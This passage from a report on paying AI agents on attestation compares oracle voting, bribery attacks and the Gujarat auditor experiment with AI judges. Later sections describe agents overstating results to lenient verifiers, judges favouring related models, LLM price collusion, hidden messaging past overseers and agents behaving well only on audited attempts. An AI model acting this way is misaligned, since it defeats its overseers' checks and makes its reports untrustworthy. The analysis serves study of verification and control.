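These results are encouraging for a payer whose judges are weaker than the agents they assess. But "honest" here means that a model reports what it believes. If two models have learned the same misconception, each one's wrong answer helps predict the other's, and both can score well. The retraining experiment used four copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they were likely to share misconceptions.

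According to *SoK*, blockchain oracles have not adopted such schemes, partly because the schemes are complicated to run, one person can pose as many voters, and they can fail when voters rely on a common source.

### The P + epsilon argument

In a Schelling vote, a voter's best choice depends on the payments, so an outsider who promises further payments can change it. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, presents an argument by Andrew Miller that this might cost the outsider nothing. Suppose the true answer is 0. The outsider makes a credible promise to everyone who votes 1. If the majority votes 0 anyway, they will each receive P + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive amount. If the majority votes 1, the outsider owes nothing. The payoffs become:

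| | You vote 0 | You vote 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Others vote 0 | P | P + ε |
| Others vote 1 | 0 | P |

Voting 1 now pays more in both rows, so voters who care only about money will choose it whatever they expect others to do. The majority votes 1, everyone who did so receives the ordinary reward P, and the outsider owes nothing. Even a voter who is sure the attempt will fail gains by joining it, because the outsider pays if it fails.

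Buterin's numerical example comes from Bitcoin mining. When he wrote, a miner earned 25 bitcoins for adding a block to the winning version of the ledger and nothing for adding one to a losing version. If someone credibly promised to pay 25.01 bitcoins for each block on a rival version if that version lost, every miner would earn more by working on the rival.

The promise costs the outsider nothing only if the false answer wins. Suppose P is $10, ε is $1, and 60 of 100 voters tell the truth regardless of the promise. If the other 40 vote for the false answer, they lose the vote and the outsider owes them $11 each, or $440 in total. Buterin suggests that Bitcoin may have survived for a similar reason, since an attacker cannot be certain that altruists are too few to defeat the plan.

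Buterin considers three countermeasures. One is to let the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the current round, so that an outsider would have to corrupt every later round as well. But a bribe actually paid in some distant round would give voters in all earlier rounds a reason to cooperate with the outsider. People also value distant income less than present income, so the outsider needs a very large but not infinite sum.

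Buterin prefers a rule proposed by Paul Sztorc. Voters put down large deposits, and those in the minority lose more the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit when the split is nearly even. With a reward of $10 and a deposit of $1,000, a briber would have to promise each voter more than roughly $1,000. The bribe still works in theory, but only if the briber can convince voters that so much money is available.

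Voters could also coordinate against the outsider. If 51% voted for the truth and 49% for the false answer, the truth would win and the minority could collect the promised payments. But each member of the 51% would earn more by joining the 49%, and if enough of them did, the false answer would win.

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, attributes the problem to the fact that the system can observe only the votes. If 80% of voters choose B, they may be honestly reporting the truth or may have been bribed to deny it, and the votes are identical in both cases. The system needs information from outside the vote to distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues reached a similar result with two worlds that produce the same rewards.

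Buterin's proposal has users settle disputed votes. Deposits stay frozen for an hour after the vote, during which anyone can contest the result by depositing 50 times the reward, P. The system then splits into two copies with separate currencies, one for each answer, and users choose which copy to keep using. Buterin assumes that users will abandon the copy with the false answer, which he calls a maximally generous assumption. A voter who opposed a false majority and contested its result would then gain 55P, while one who contested a true result would lose 60P, so voting for the truth is the only equilibrium. Programs that cannot judge the facts would follow the copy whose currency had the higher market price.

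In later work, the outcome depends on the terms of the bribe. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, study ledgers maintained by their token holders. If a briber pays everyone who misbehaves as instructed, it is an equilibrium for everyone to take the bribe but not for everyone to stay honest. There are also equilibria in which some people take the bribe and the attack still fails. If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, both universal honesty and universal bribery are equilibria. Miller's promise differs from both schemes because it pays only if the attack fails.

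Karakostas and colleagues find that slashing can make honesty an equilibrium again when the briber pays for misbehaviour itself. This requires the system to identify the offenders. On a ledger it often can, because someone who signs two contradictory versions leaves proof. A false vote about an event in the world leaves no such proof, and if the false answer wins, a rule that punishes the minority takes the honest voters' deposits.

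### What it costs to force a decision

The usual security condition for such a vote is that the cost of corruption must exceed the gain from it. Kota describes UMA's version, which is that buying enough tokens to control the vote should cost more than anyone could make from a false result. With N tokens staked, a price p and a threshold θ, the condition is

θ × N × p > G,

where G is the largest possible gain.

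Suppose voters have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each and an answer needs 65% of them. The tokens behind a decision are then worth 0.65 × 20 million × $1 = $13 million. The condition holds if a false result could earn its beneficiaries $5 million, but not if it could earn them $20 million.

The $13 million figure assumes that existing voters sell their staked tokens to the buyer, who stakes them again. If the buyer instead adds new tokens to the 20 million, they need about 37.1 million to hold 65% of the larger total. At the same price, those would cost about $37.1 million, and heavy buying would push the price up. These figures are purchase prices, though, and the buyer still owns the tokens after the vote. If the price has dropped by 30% by then, the loss on 13 million tokens is $3.9 million.

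Borrowing tokens also changes the cost of an attack, because the borrower pays a fee and returns the tokens, leaving the lender to bear any fall in their price. A briber doesn't need to acquire the tokens at all and only has to offer voters more than they expect to lose by cooperating. That loss may be far less than their tokens are worth, particularly if the rules punish only the losing side. Some ways of influencing the vote could therefore cost less than $13 million. Liu and colleagues' proposal for a second review tries to bring the voters' expected loss closer to the value of their tokens by letting a reviewer take deposits from the winning side.

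If the token's price falls to 50 cents, the $13 million becomes $6.5 million, while the bets that depend on the vote stay the same size. *SoK* warns of a spiral in which successful attacks lower the price, which makes the next attack cheaper. The same tokens also have to cover every market they decide at about the same time, as in Liu and colleagues' design.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, argues that the token's price protects the system by giving holders a strong incentive to vote properly. "If it's a broken or manipulated system, the UMA token becomes worthless," he told DL News during the dispute over Zelensky's suit. That is a good reason for a large holder to vote properly when their vote could decide the outcome.

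Karakostas and colleagues show how the same fall in price can help an attacker once people expect the attack to succeed. Suppose a voter would forfeit 1,000 tokens, worth $1 each, for taking a bribe. Refusing the bribe would save the voter $1,000 at that price, but only $100 if everyone else has already taken bribes and the price is heading for 10 cents. An attacker can therefore keep everyone bribed for less money when the attack does more damage to the price.

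In a longer version of a paper first circulated in 2018, Budish makes a broader criticism of security that depends on the cost of an attack. The threat of a collapse in value can deter attackers, but a system that relies on that threat is exposed to collapse. Budish contrasts this with trust based on law, reputation and collateral, where society or a firm pays a fixed cost and can then protect much more activity at little extra expense. In the illustration, protecting twice as much potential gain takes twice the value in staked tokens.

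### Whether spreading votes makes bribery cheaper

It seems natural that a vote divided among thousands of people should be harder to buy than one controlled by a few. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, reaches the opposite conclusion for Bitcoin-style mining. Let U be the future income a miner loses if an attack succeeds, u the income given up by taking part, and δ the probability that this miner's participation decides the outcome. The miner's expected loss from joining is at most

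u + δU.

Budish's earlier estimate included compensation to miners for all of U. For a miner with U = $10,000, u = $10 and δ = 0.1%, Newman's formula gives $20, while Budish's approach gives about $10,010. Most of the harm from a successful attack falls on other people, and the miner would suffer their own share whether or not they joined the attack.

A smaller miner has less future income to lose and is less likely to be decisive. If both the income and the chance of being decisive are proportional to size, halving a miner's size cuts δU to a quarter. Dividing the same mining power among twice as many miners therefore halves the total of this term. The result assumes that miners care only about mining income, that they trust the promise of payment, and that small miners hold most of the mining power. The formula covers compensation for lost income but not the expense of finding and persuading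 thousands of people, or any reluctance they have to damage a system they believe in.

In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) study organisations whose members govern them by voting on a blockchain. They measure decentralisation by grouping members into blocs with similar interests, since a thousand accounts whose owners always want the same outcome amount to one large voter. They prove that the risk of systemic bribery rises with decentralisation, but that bribery must then operate on a large scale to succeed. They considered systemic bribery a future threat, because most of these organisations were still too concentrated for anyone to need it.

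Austgen and colleagues price a vote differently from Newman. They assume that changing a vote costs slightly more than twice what the voter stands to gain from the preferred outcome, because the voter gives up that gain and accepts an equal loss, whether or not the vote is decisive. If the same interests are divided among more people, the total cost of bribing them stays about the same, whereas in Newman's model it falls. Which model is more realistic depends on whether voters think about their own influence or simply dislike voting for an outcome that would hurt them.

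A few large holders may be able to force a result without bribing anyone, so concentrating tokens is no remedy. Low turnout adds to their power. In an example from Austgen and colleagues, the holders of half the tokens do not vote, and the smaller voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can still defeat it.

*SoK* supports secret ballots, random panels of voters, and larger panels with higher fees on appeal. A small panel has fewer tokens behind its decision, which saves money in routine cases but makes contested ones depend on the appeal.

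### The Ukraine mineral-deal market

In March 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree before April to President Trump's proposed deal giving the United States access to Ukrainian mineral resources. About $7 million had gone into the market. The implied probability of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, a CoinDesk article. UMA's voters had upheld a challenged proposal to resolve the market as "Yes".

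Suspicion fell on large token holders. An earlier CoinDesk article, *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), identified one of the five largest voters as the owner of a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens and had voted "Yes". *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* reports 5 million tokens in three accounts with 25% of the votes. The two counts may cover different sets of accounts.

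Neither holding was enough to win alone. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the votes, there were about 20 million votes, and a 65% majority required 13 million. Other people must have supplied at least 8 million of those. They may have been allies, may have misread the evidence, or may have voted for the answer they expected to win. *SoK* cites this market as an example of the fear that voters will follow large holders who visibly back a wrong answer early. UMA's ballot is secret, so any such signal would have had to come from elsewhere, such as public discussion.

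The known profits were small. According to CoinDesk, the most successful account won just over $55,000 and the least successful lost about $73,000. One person can trade through several accounts, so someone could have gained more. CoinDesk estimated that 1.3 million tokens would have cost more than $2 million, and found that the wallet had begun collecting them over a year earlier. Buying them for this market would have made little sense, but someone who already owned them could use them without buying more.

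CoinDesk's estimate implies a price of at least $1.54 per token. At that price, 13 million tokens would have cost about $20 million, almost three times the market's total trading volume. The market therefore met the security condition by a wide margin but still produced the wrong answer. Meeting the condition means that buying control of a vote would be unprofitable, but it doesn't ensure that people who already own the tokens will examine the evidence.

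Polymarket told its users that the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification". It refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure", and said it was working with UMA to prevent it from happening again. CoinDesk reports that Polymarket also defended UMA's voting process. UMA's supporters denied that there had been a governance attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. They could be right in the narrow sense that UMA's rules make the winning vote the answer, but the traders had bet on what Ukraine would do.

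*Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* cites an X user who also rejected the claim that it was an attack and blamed both companies for negligence. According to this user, Polymarket issued its clarification only after all the votes had been committed. That would explain why voters did not follow it, but they did not need the clarification to find out whether Ukraine had signed.

### Which parts carry over to AI judges

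A deposit deters the person who owns it. If a vendor that sells graders to AI laboratories had to forfeit $100,000 for a faulty one, it would have a reason to test its graders more carefully. The AI judge inside the grader would have no money at stake, so losing the deposit would not change its verdicts unless the vendor retrained or replaced the judge. A developer could penalise the judge in training instead, but only for errors that somebody had found.

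Schelling's reasoning also assumes that attesters try to anticipate one another. AI judges that assess the same work separately may agree for a simpler reason, such as overlapping training data. If a developer trained them with a reward for matching the majority, they could easily earn it by following any bias they share. For example, a panel that tends to prefer longer answers could agree almost perfectly by always choosing the longer one. Rewarding agreement is therefore riskier with similar models than with people who have independent access to the facts.

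The largest difference is how a false report comes about. Miller's argument assumes an outsider who makes an offer and voters who understand it. Training can produce false reports without either, because it strengthens whatever behavior the verifier accepts. An agent that happens to overstate its results to a lenient judge will do so more often. Nobody offers or takes a bribe, and the developer pays for the computing time in which the agent finds the judge's weakness.

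A cost of corruption in dollars therefore has no direct equivalent in training. The closest quantity is the number of attempts it takes before the judge accepts bad work. A developer lowers that number by making the judge more lenient, and makes reaching it more likely by training for longer. A larger deposit would not change the number or the chance of reaching it.

The studies of reward hacking by Desai, Cole, Bercovich, Phan and their colleagues measured how agents exploit their tasks and verifiers. They did not test whether outsiders bribe AI judges during training. When a developer owns the judge and controls access to it, the protection against bribery resembles that of Budish's firm, which pays a fixed cost for trust, more than that of a vote among strangers. The token-vote analysis applies more directly where the decisions of people who hold stakes determine what agents earn, as on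 the Bittensor network.

Peer prediction transfers to AI agents more easily than deposits do because its score can serve directly as a training reward, as it did in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. The models in that experiment answered questions, whereas a long-horizon agent also changes files, accounts and websites. If an agent and its peers all read the same false log, their reports may predict one another very well and still be wrong about what happened.

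## Attesters with an interest in the answer: auditors, voters and AI judges

An attester who has their own reason to give a false report doesn't need to be bribed to give one. Auditors who depend on their clients for work have such a reason, and so do voters who have bet on the question they are deciding. AI judges have no money at stake, but some rate work more highly when they or a related model produced it.

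### Interested reports and honest mistakes

An attester has a conflict of interest if they would gain from one answer whether or not it is true. In the crop insurance example, a weather station keeper who also owns insured fields has a conflict of interest, even if all the keeper's readings have been accurate. Collusion is coordination between parties whose reports other people treat as independent. The keeper and a farmer collude if they agree to report a dry June and share the payout. Capture is lasting influence by the beneficiaries over who attests or which rules attesters follow. A farmers' association that appoints the station keepers may never need to ask for a low reading, because keepers who want another term can guess what it prefers.

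None of this is the same as correlated error, in which several honest attesters make the same mistake. Three keepers whose gauges came from one faulty batch will all report too little rain, whoever gains from it. If they sold the insurance instead of buying it, the gauges would still read low, but a self-interested keeper would start reporting more rain. The effect of an interest is therefore

P(reports "dry" | gains from "dry") − P(reports "dry" | gains from "wet"),

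with the same evidence in both cases. For an honest mistake, the difference is zero. The two problems also need different remedies. Gauges from another manufacturer would correct the faulty batch, but they would not help much if the association still appointed everyone who read them.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In many industries, firms choose and pay their own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their wastewater and smoke on three visits.

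Under the scheme, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

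The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.

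In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the repeat measurement from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the usual spread of such measurements. They then averaged the results across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because the formula averages positive and negative differences, an overstatement for one pollutant could cancel out an understatement for another.

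Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where the auditors did not expect them to. The clearest results are for soot and dust from boilers. The table gives the share of readings just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
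| Reformed arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for these particles, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. The gap between 39% and 14% in the table suggests that some false reporting continued.

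About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

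The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from plants far above them. This was probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

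### What the experiment can credit

Random assignment of plants to the two arrangements supports a causal claim about the reforms as a whole. It cannot show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors, paying them from a pool, repeating their measurements or rewarding accuracy, because every reformed plant got the same combination. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The timing gives some evidence that the accuracy bonuses had an effect. When they began in the second year, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while reports at the other plants stayed flat. Anything else that changed for the reformed plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. The evidence that the repeat measurements had an effect is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old arrangement when a college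 had recently checked one of their clients.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant. The reforms therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. Higher income does not explain the result either, since a firm could have spent its extra earnings on any of its audits. Doing the work properly also cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor would often have made more profit by inventing the readings.

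Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant and its auditor could undo the higher fee with a side payment. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. This reasoning is plausible, but it comes from economic theory, not from the experiment's results.

Max Bazerman and colleagues had objected to paid auditing on psychological grounds, arguing that auditors closely involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to. In Gujarat the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed, so a large part of the bias was within their control. But the test lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

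### UMA's voters and their bets

In April 2026, Garrick Wilhelm bet $567 on Polymarket that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this counted. UMA's token holders had to settle the dispute. The Wall Street Journal investigation *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) points out that nothing stops these holders from voting on questions they have bet on.

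*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Those voters could have bet on something, but not necessarily on the disputes they voted on. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. ReadOn's *Strange Judges* puts the number at more than 300 disputes. The one-in-five figure is probably an underestimate, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody has connected to them.

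A voter's stake in the answer is not enough to show dishonesty. Voters who side with their own bets may be choosing whichever answer pays them, or they may have bet on the answer they believed and then voted for it. Telling these apart would require evidence of how the same people vote when they have bet the other way or have no bet.

Some people with influence over a market's outcome choose not to trade in it. *SoK*, the survey of prediction markets, describes a $44 million Polymarket contract from October 2024 on whom an HBO documentary would name as Bitcoin's inventor. It reports that the film's director said he had not traded and had advised his team not to. UMA could adopt a similar rule for its voters, but it would be hard to enforce while most of them are anonymous.

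UMA.rocks, a start-up that lets token holders pool their votes and delegate them to a committee, accounts for around 8% of votes in recent disputes, according to ReadOn. It removed a committee member known as Scout after allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but acknowledged that he routinely bet on disputes in which he was voting. He defended the practice to the Journal, saying that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest" and that voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

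Scout has a point about effort, since a voter with no bet gains little from careful research. But a bet pays for one particular answer. The bonus in Gujarat paid auditors for matching a later measurement, which gave them a reason to do the work without a reason to prefer one result. UMA could copy this bonus only for questions that better evidence eventually settles, and many disputes are about wording.

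After the dispute over Zelensky's suit, UMA.rocks set up its committee to decide votes that its team used to decide, according to Polymarket Guide's *Exclusive Interview*. The founder interviewed planned to leave the committee eventually to avoid conflicts of interest. A committee reduces one person's influence but does not remove a conflict of interest that several members share.

### How much power the largest wallets have

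Voting power can be concentrated among a few voters even if none of them has placed a bet. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets controlled more than half of the votes in most disputes. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that Bloomberg examined three years of votes and found that nine wallets had cast about half of the UMA votes used to settle Polymarket contracts. More than 6,400 addresses had taken part, and the nine were on the winning side in almost every dispute, according to Coinlive.

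The last finding is weaker evidence of abuse than it appears. An answer needs 65% of the votes, so if nine wallets hold half the votes in a dispute, no answer can pass without support from some of them. They therefore win partly because of their size, and voters who correctly identify the truth would also usually win. If all nine acted together, they could block any answer, and they would need only 30% of the other votes to pass one. Nobody has shown that they do act together. The number of wallets is also only a rough guide to the number of people, since one person can own several wallets and one wallet can hold votes for a pool such as UMA.rocks.

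Reposts of the Bloomberg article give different trading volumes for the roughly 230 contracts disputed in April 2026. Outlook Money reports more than $1 billion, while Coinlive reports more than $10 billion. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Polymarket's total trading in the first quarter was $26.2 billion, according to ReadOn, or less than $9 billion a month, and the disputed contracts were under 1% of all contracts. Coinlive relays a Chinese news service, and its figure may be a mistranslation, since Chinese writes one billion as "ten hundred-millions".

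A Polymarket spokeswoman replied that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a vote and that the system "distributes resolution authority across a transparent, marketwide framework", according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Coinlive reports that disputes become more common as the amount traded rises, so the share of money affected is probably larger. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had conceded in March that the process was "messy" and promised improvements. UMA's general defence, which its chief executive gave in 2025, is that holders would destroy the value of their own tokens by voting dishonestly, though this is a weaker deterrent for someone with a large bet and few tokens.

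Kalshi, an exchange registered with a federal regulator, settles disputes itself. It told Devor (2026), a reporter for Barron's, that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event. Its staff don't need to own a token to decide a case, but traders must trust the company that wrote the rules to interpret them. Domer, a trader who has used prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither company had got the process right and that both needed to be much more transparent.

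### AI judges that prefer familiar work

An AI judge may behave as if it had a conflict of interest, even though it gains nothing when a particular agent wins. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a general bias.

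In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng investigated why language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those of people and two other models about 74% of the time. When the researchers trained other models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it also grew. A judge may therefore favour its own writing even when it is not told who wrote it.

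An AI judge's preference for its own answers is justified when those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was the case, using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Letting the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the problem.

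An AI judge's preference for its own work can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own work and that of other models from the same company. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favoured models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. This matters to developers who use one strong model to write training examples and then to grade the result. All these judges are older than the leading models of 2026, so the studies are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is now.

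The harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to the score of everything a related model writes. In a contest between two companies' agents, that could decide the winner. In training that compares several attempts by one model, all the attempts get the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. But if the bonus is larger for attempts that sound more like the judge, subtracting the average doesn't fully remove it, and training would reward the style along with the work. Even a uniform bonus matters if there is a pass mark, because it lets weak attempts pass.

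### Collusion among AI agents

Agents can reach a result that resembles collusion without anyone asking them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in their instructions changed the size of the gap. Each model saw only the market's history and had no channel for making an agreement, so a payer looking for secret messages would have found none.

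*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could pass information to one another in text that looks ordinary to an overseer. The models tested had limited ability to do this, but GPT-4 was markedly better at it than earlier models. The researchers set the models this task, so the results are little evidence of how often models would do it unprompted.

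The most relevant arrangement for rewards is one copy of a model checking another copy's work. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) assumed that the two copies would cooperate against the developer. One way they proposed to make the checker useful anyway was to mix faulty programs prepared by the developer into the work being checked. A checker that lets its partner's faulty programs through will be exposed when it also passes the developer's, unless it can tell the two apart. In both this approach and the repeat measurements in Gujarat, whoever relies on the attester judges it on cases where they know the answer.

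These experiments show that collusion is possible, but not that AI judges have colluded with agents during ordinary training. Favouritism towards related models is better documented and requires no coordination. A developer who sees a judge pass too much of an agent's work therefore has reason to look for a shared preference before suspecting collusion.

### Who builds, chooses and pays for the verifier

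The same company often trains an agent, writes or buys its verifier, and decides when the verifier is good enough. Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on what the score is for. If the score is used only in training, the company mostly wants it to be accurate, because false rewards produce a worse model. But a team whose standing depends on rising rewards gains from a lenient verifier, and a vendor that sells graders to the company has reason to avoid ones that make the company's model look bad.

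When the company publishes a score, or shows it to a regulator or client, its position is closer to that of a plant in Gujarat, because it gains from a high score and chooses who produces it. An outside evaluator that relies on the company for fees or early access to its models can be independent in name and still worry about not being invited back.

Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of its effects. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. This suggests that separating teams inside one firm can help, though the firm must then act on the less welcome opinion. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid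 agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Each of the Gujarat reforms has a possible counterpart for AI evaluations.

| Reform in Gujarat | Pressure it reduced | Counterpart for a published AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Plants choosing lenient auditors | An outside body picks the evaluator |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Payment for a favourable report | Developers pay into a common fund |
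| Repeat measurements | Invented or careless readings | A second team reruns a random sample |
| Accuracy bonus | Little reward for careful work | Evaluators earn more when reruns agree with them |

The analogy is weakest for the repeat measurements. Two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, but two evaluators may disagree about a research report without either being careless. An evaluator may also need weeks to learn how a new model works, much as a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. These save effort but give the two sides more time to become friendly.

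### How often to audit

Random audits discourage false reports if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Let a be the chance that somebody audits a report, d the chance that an audit recognises a false one, L the penalty and G the gain from lying. Lying does not pay if

a × d × L > G.

Suppose a college repeats 20% of an auditor's readings and recognises a false one 90% of the time. If discovery would cost the auditor 100,000 rupees in lost work, a plant would have to offer more than 18,000 rupees for each false reading. Halving the audits would halve this minimum bribe. Without audits, the auditor's expected loss is zero however large the penalty, so higher pay alone does little. Duflo and colleagues cite a consistent finding from a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

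The audits must also be hard to predict. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit and switch them off afterwards. The colleges came unannounced. An agent that can tell which attempts a developer will audit could likewise behave well only on those attempts.

Under UMA's rules, supporters of a false answer that wins lose nothing unless the token's price falls, so d is close to zero for a group large enough to force a result. The appeal that Liu and colleagues propose would raise d.

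For a model in training, the penalty is a lower reward. Suppose a hack always passes the verifier and earns 1, an audit catches it with probability π (a × d), and a caught attempt earns −L. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability h, the honest method earns more on average when

π(1 + L) > 1 − h.

With π at 20%, the penalty must exceed 1.5 if honest attempts succeed half the time, and 3.75 if they succeed only 5% of the time. Hard tasks, including many long ones, therefore need larger penalties or more audits. But a very large penalty can teach the model to avoid the task. If audits wrongly condemn 1% of honest successes and the penalty is 100, an honest success earns slightly less than zero on average.

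### Using audits to correct a model

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which proved that wrongly accepted answers ("hacks") cannot be identified from the training record alone, also tests a way to use audits. Moya and colleagues let an auditor see the true verdict on some accepted answers. The simplest correction changes the model to make the audited hacks less likely. But hacks and correct answers depend on the same weights, so this can also make correct answers rarer, as it did at first in one of their small simulations.

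Their improved version removes the part of the correction that would change how fast the verifier's acceptance rate is rising. In their model, every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so

P(accepted) = P(correct) + P(hack).

If the correction lowers the second term without changing the total, the first term must rise by the same amount. This helps only if the correction is stronger than the ordinary reward's pressure towards hacking. If that pressure persists, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of hacks levels off above zero, and doubling the strength of the correction halves that level.

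The test used the digit-replacement task described earlier, on which 2.2% of answers were correct after ordinary training. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it checked each one with a probability of one in four.

A quarter of the audits did nearly as well as all of them, but the task made this easier than usual. The main hack was to copy the misleading hint in the prompt, so catching some copies taught the model about the rest. Long tasks offer many different shortcuts, and catching one may teach the model nothing about another. The formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover every hack the model might produce. If 10 of 10,000 accepted attempts use a rare shortcut and the developer audits 5% at random, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the audit misses all ten.

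The auditor in the experiment was also always right, because a program could check every digit. An engineer might need a day to audit a ten-hour programming task and could still be wrong. Another AI judge could miss the same errors as the verifier or prefer the agent's style, and the correction would then reinforce the errors it was meant to remove. Moya and colleagues leave training with limited and imperfect audits to future work.

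## Systems that pay AI agents on an attestation

When a smart contract holds an AI agent's fee and releases it once someone reports that the work is done, the oracle problem and the problem of verifying the agent's work become the same problem.

### One job through escrow

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard Ethereum contract for paying an agent to do a job, such as comparing the prices of 20 suppliers for $200. The client describes the job and deposits the fee, the agent (the "provider") submits its work, and an evaluator marks the job as completed or rejected. The evaluator can be a person, an AI judge or another contract. The contract pays the agent if the job is marked as completed, and refunds the client if it is rejected or expires without a decision. Only the evaluator can mark a job as completed, so the evaluator is the attester.

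| Stage | What should happen | What the evaluator can do wrongly | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Client describes the job and names an evaluator | Take on work it cannot assess, or hide a tie to one side | Either side |
| Deposit | Client puts $200 in escrow | Reject the job after the provider has started but before it submits | Provider |
| Submission | Provider submits a link to its comparison | Ignore the link, or check a different version | Either side |
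| Evaluation | Evaluator approves good work and rejects bad | Approve bad work | Client |
| | | Reject good work | Provider |
| Release or refund | Contract follows the decision | Stay silent until the job expires | Provider |

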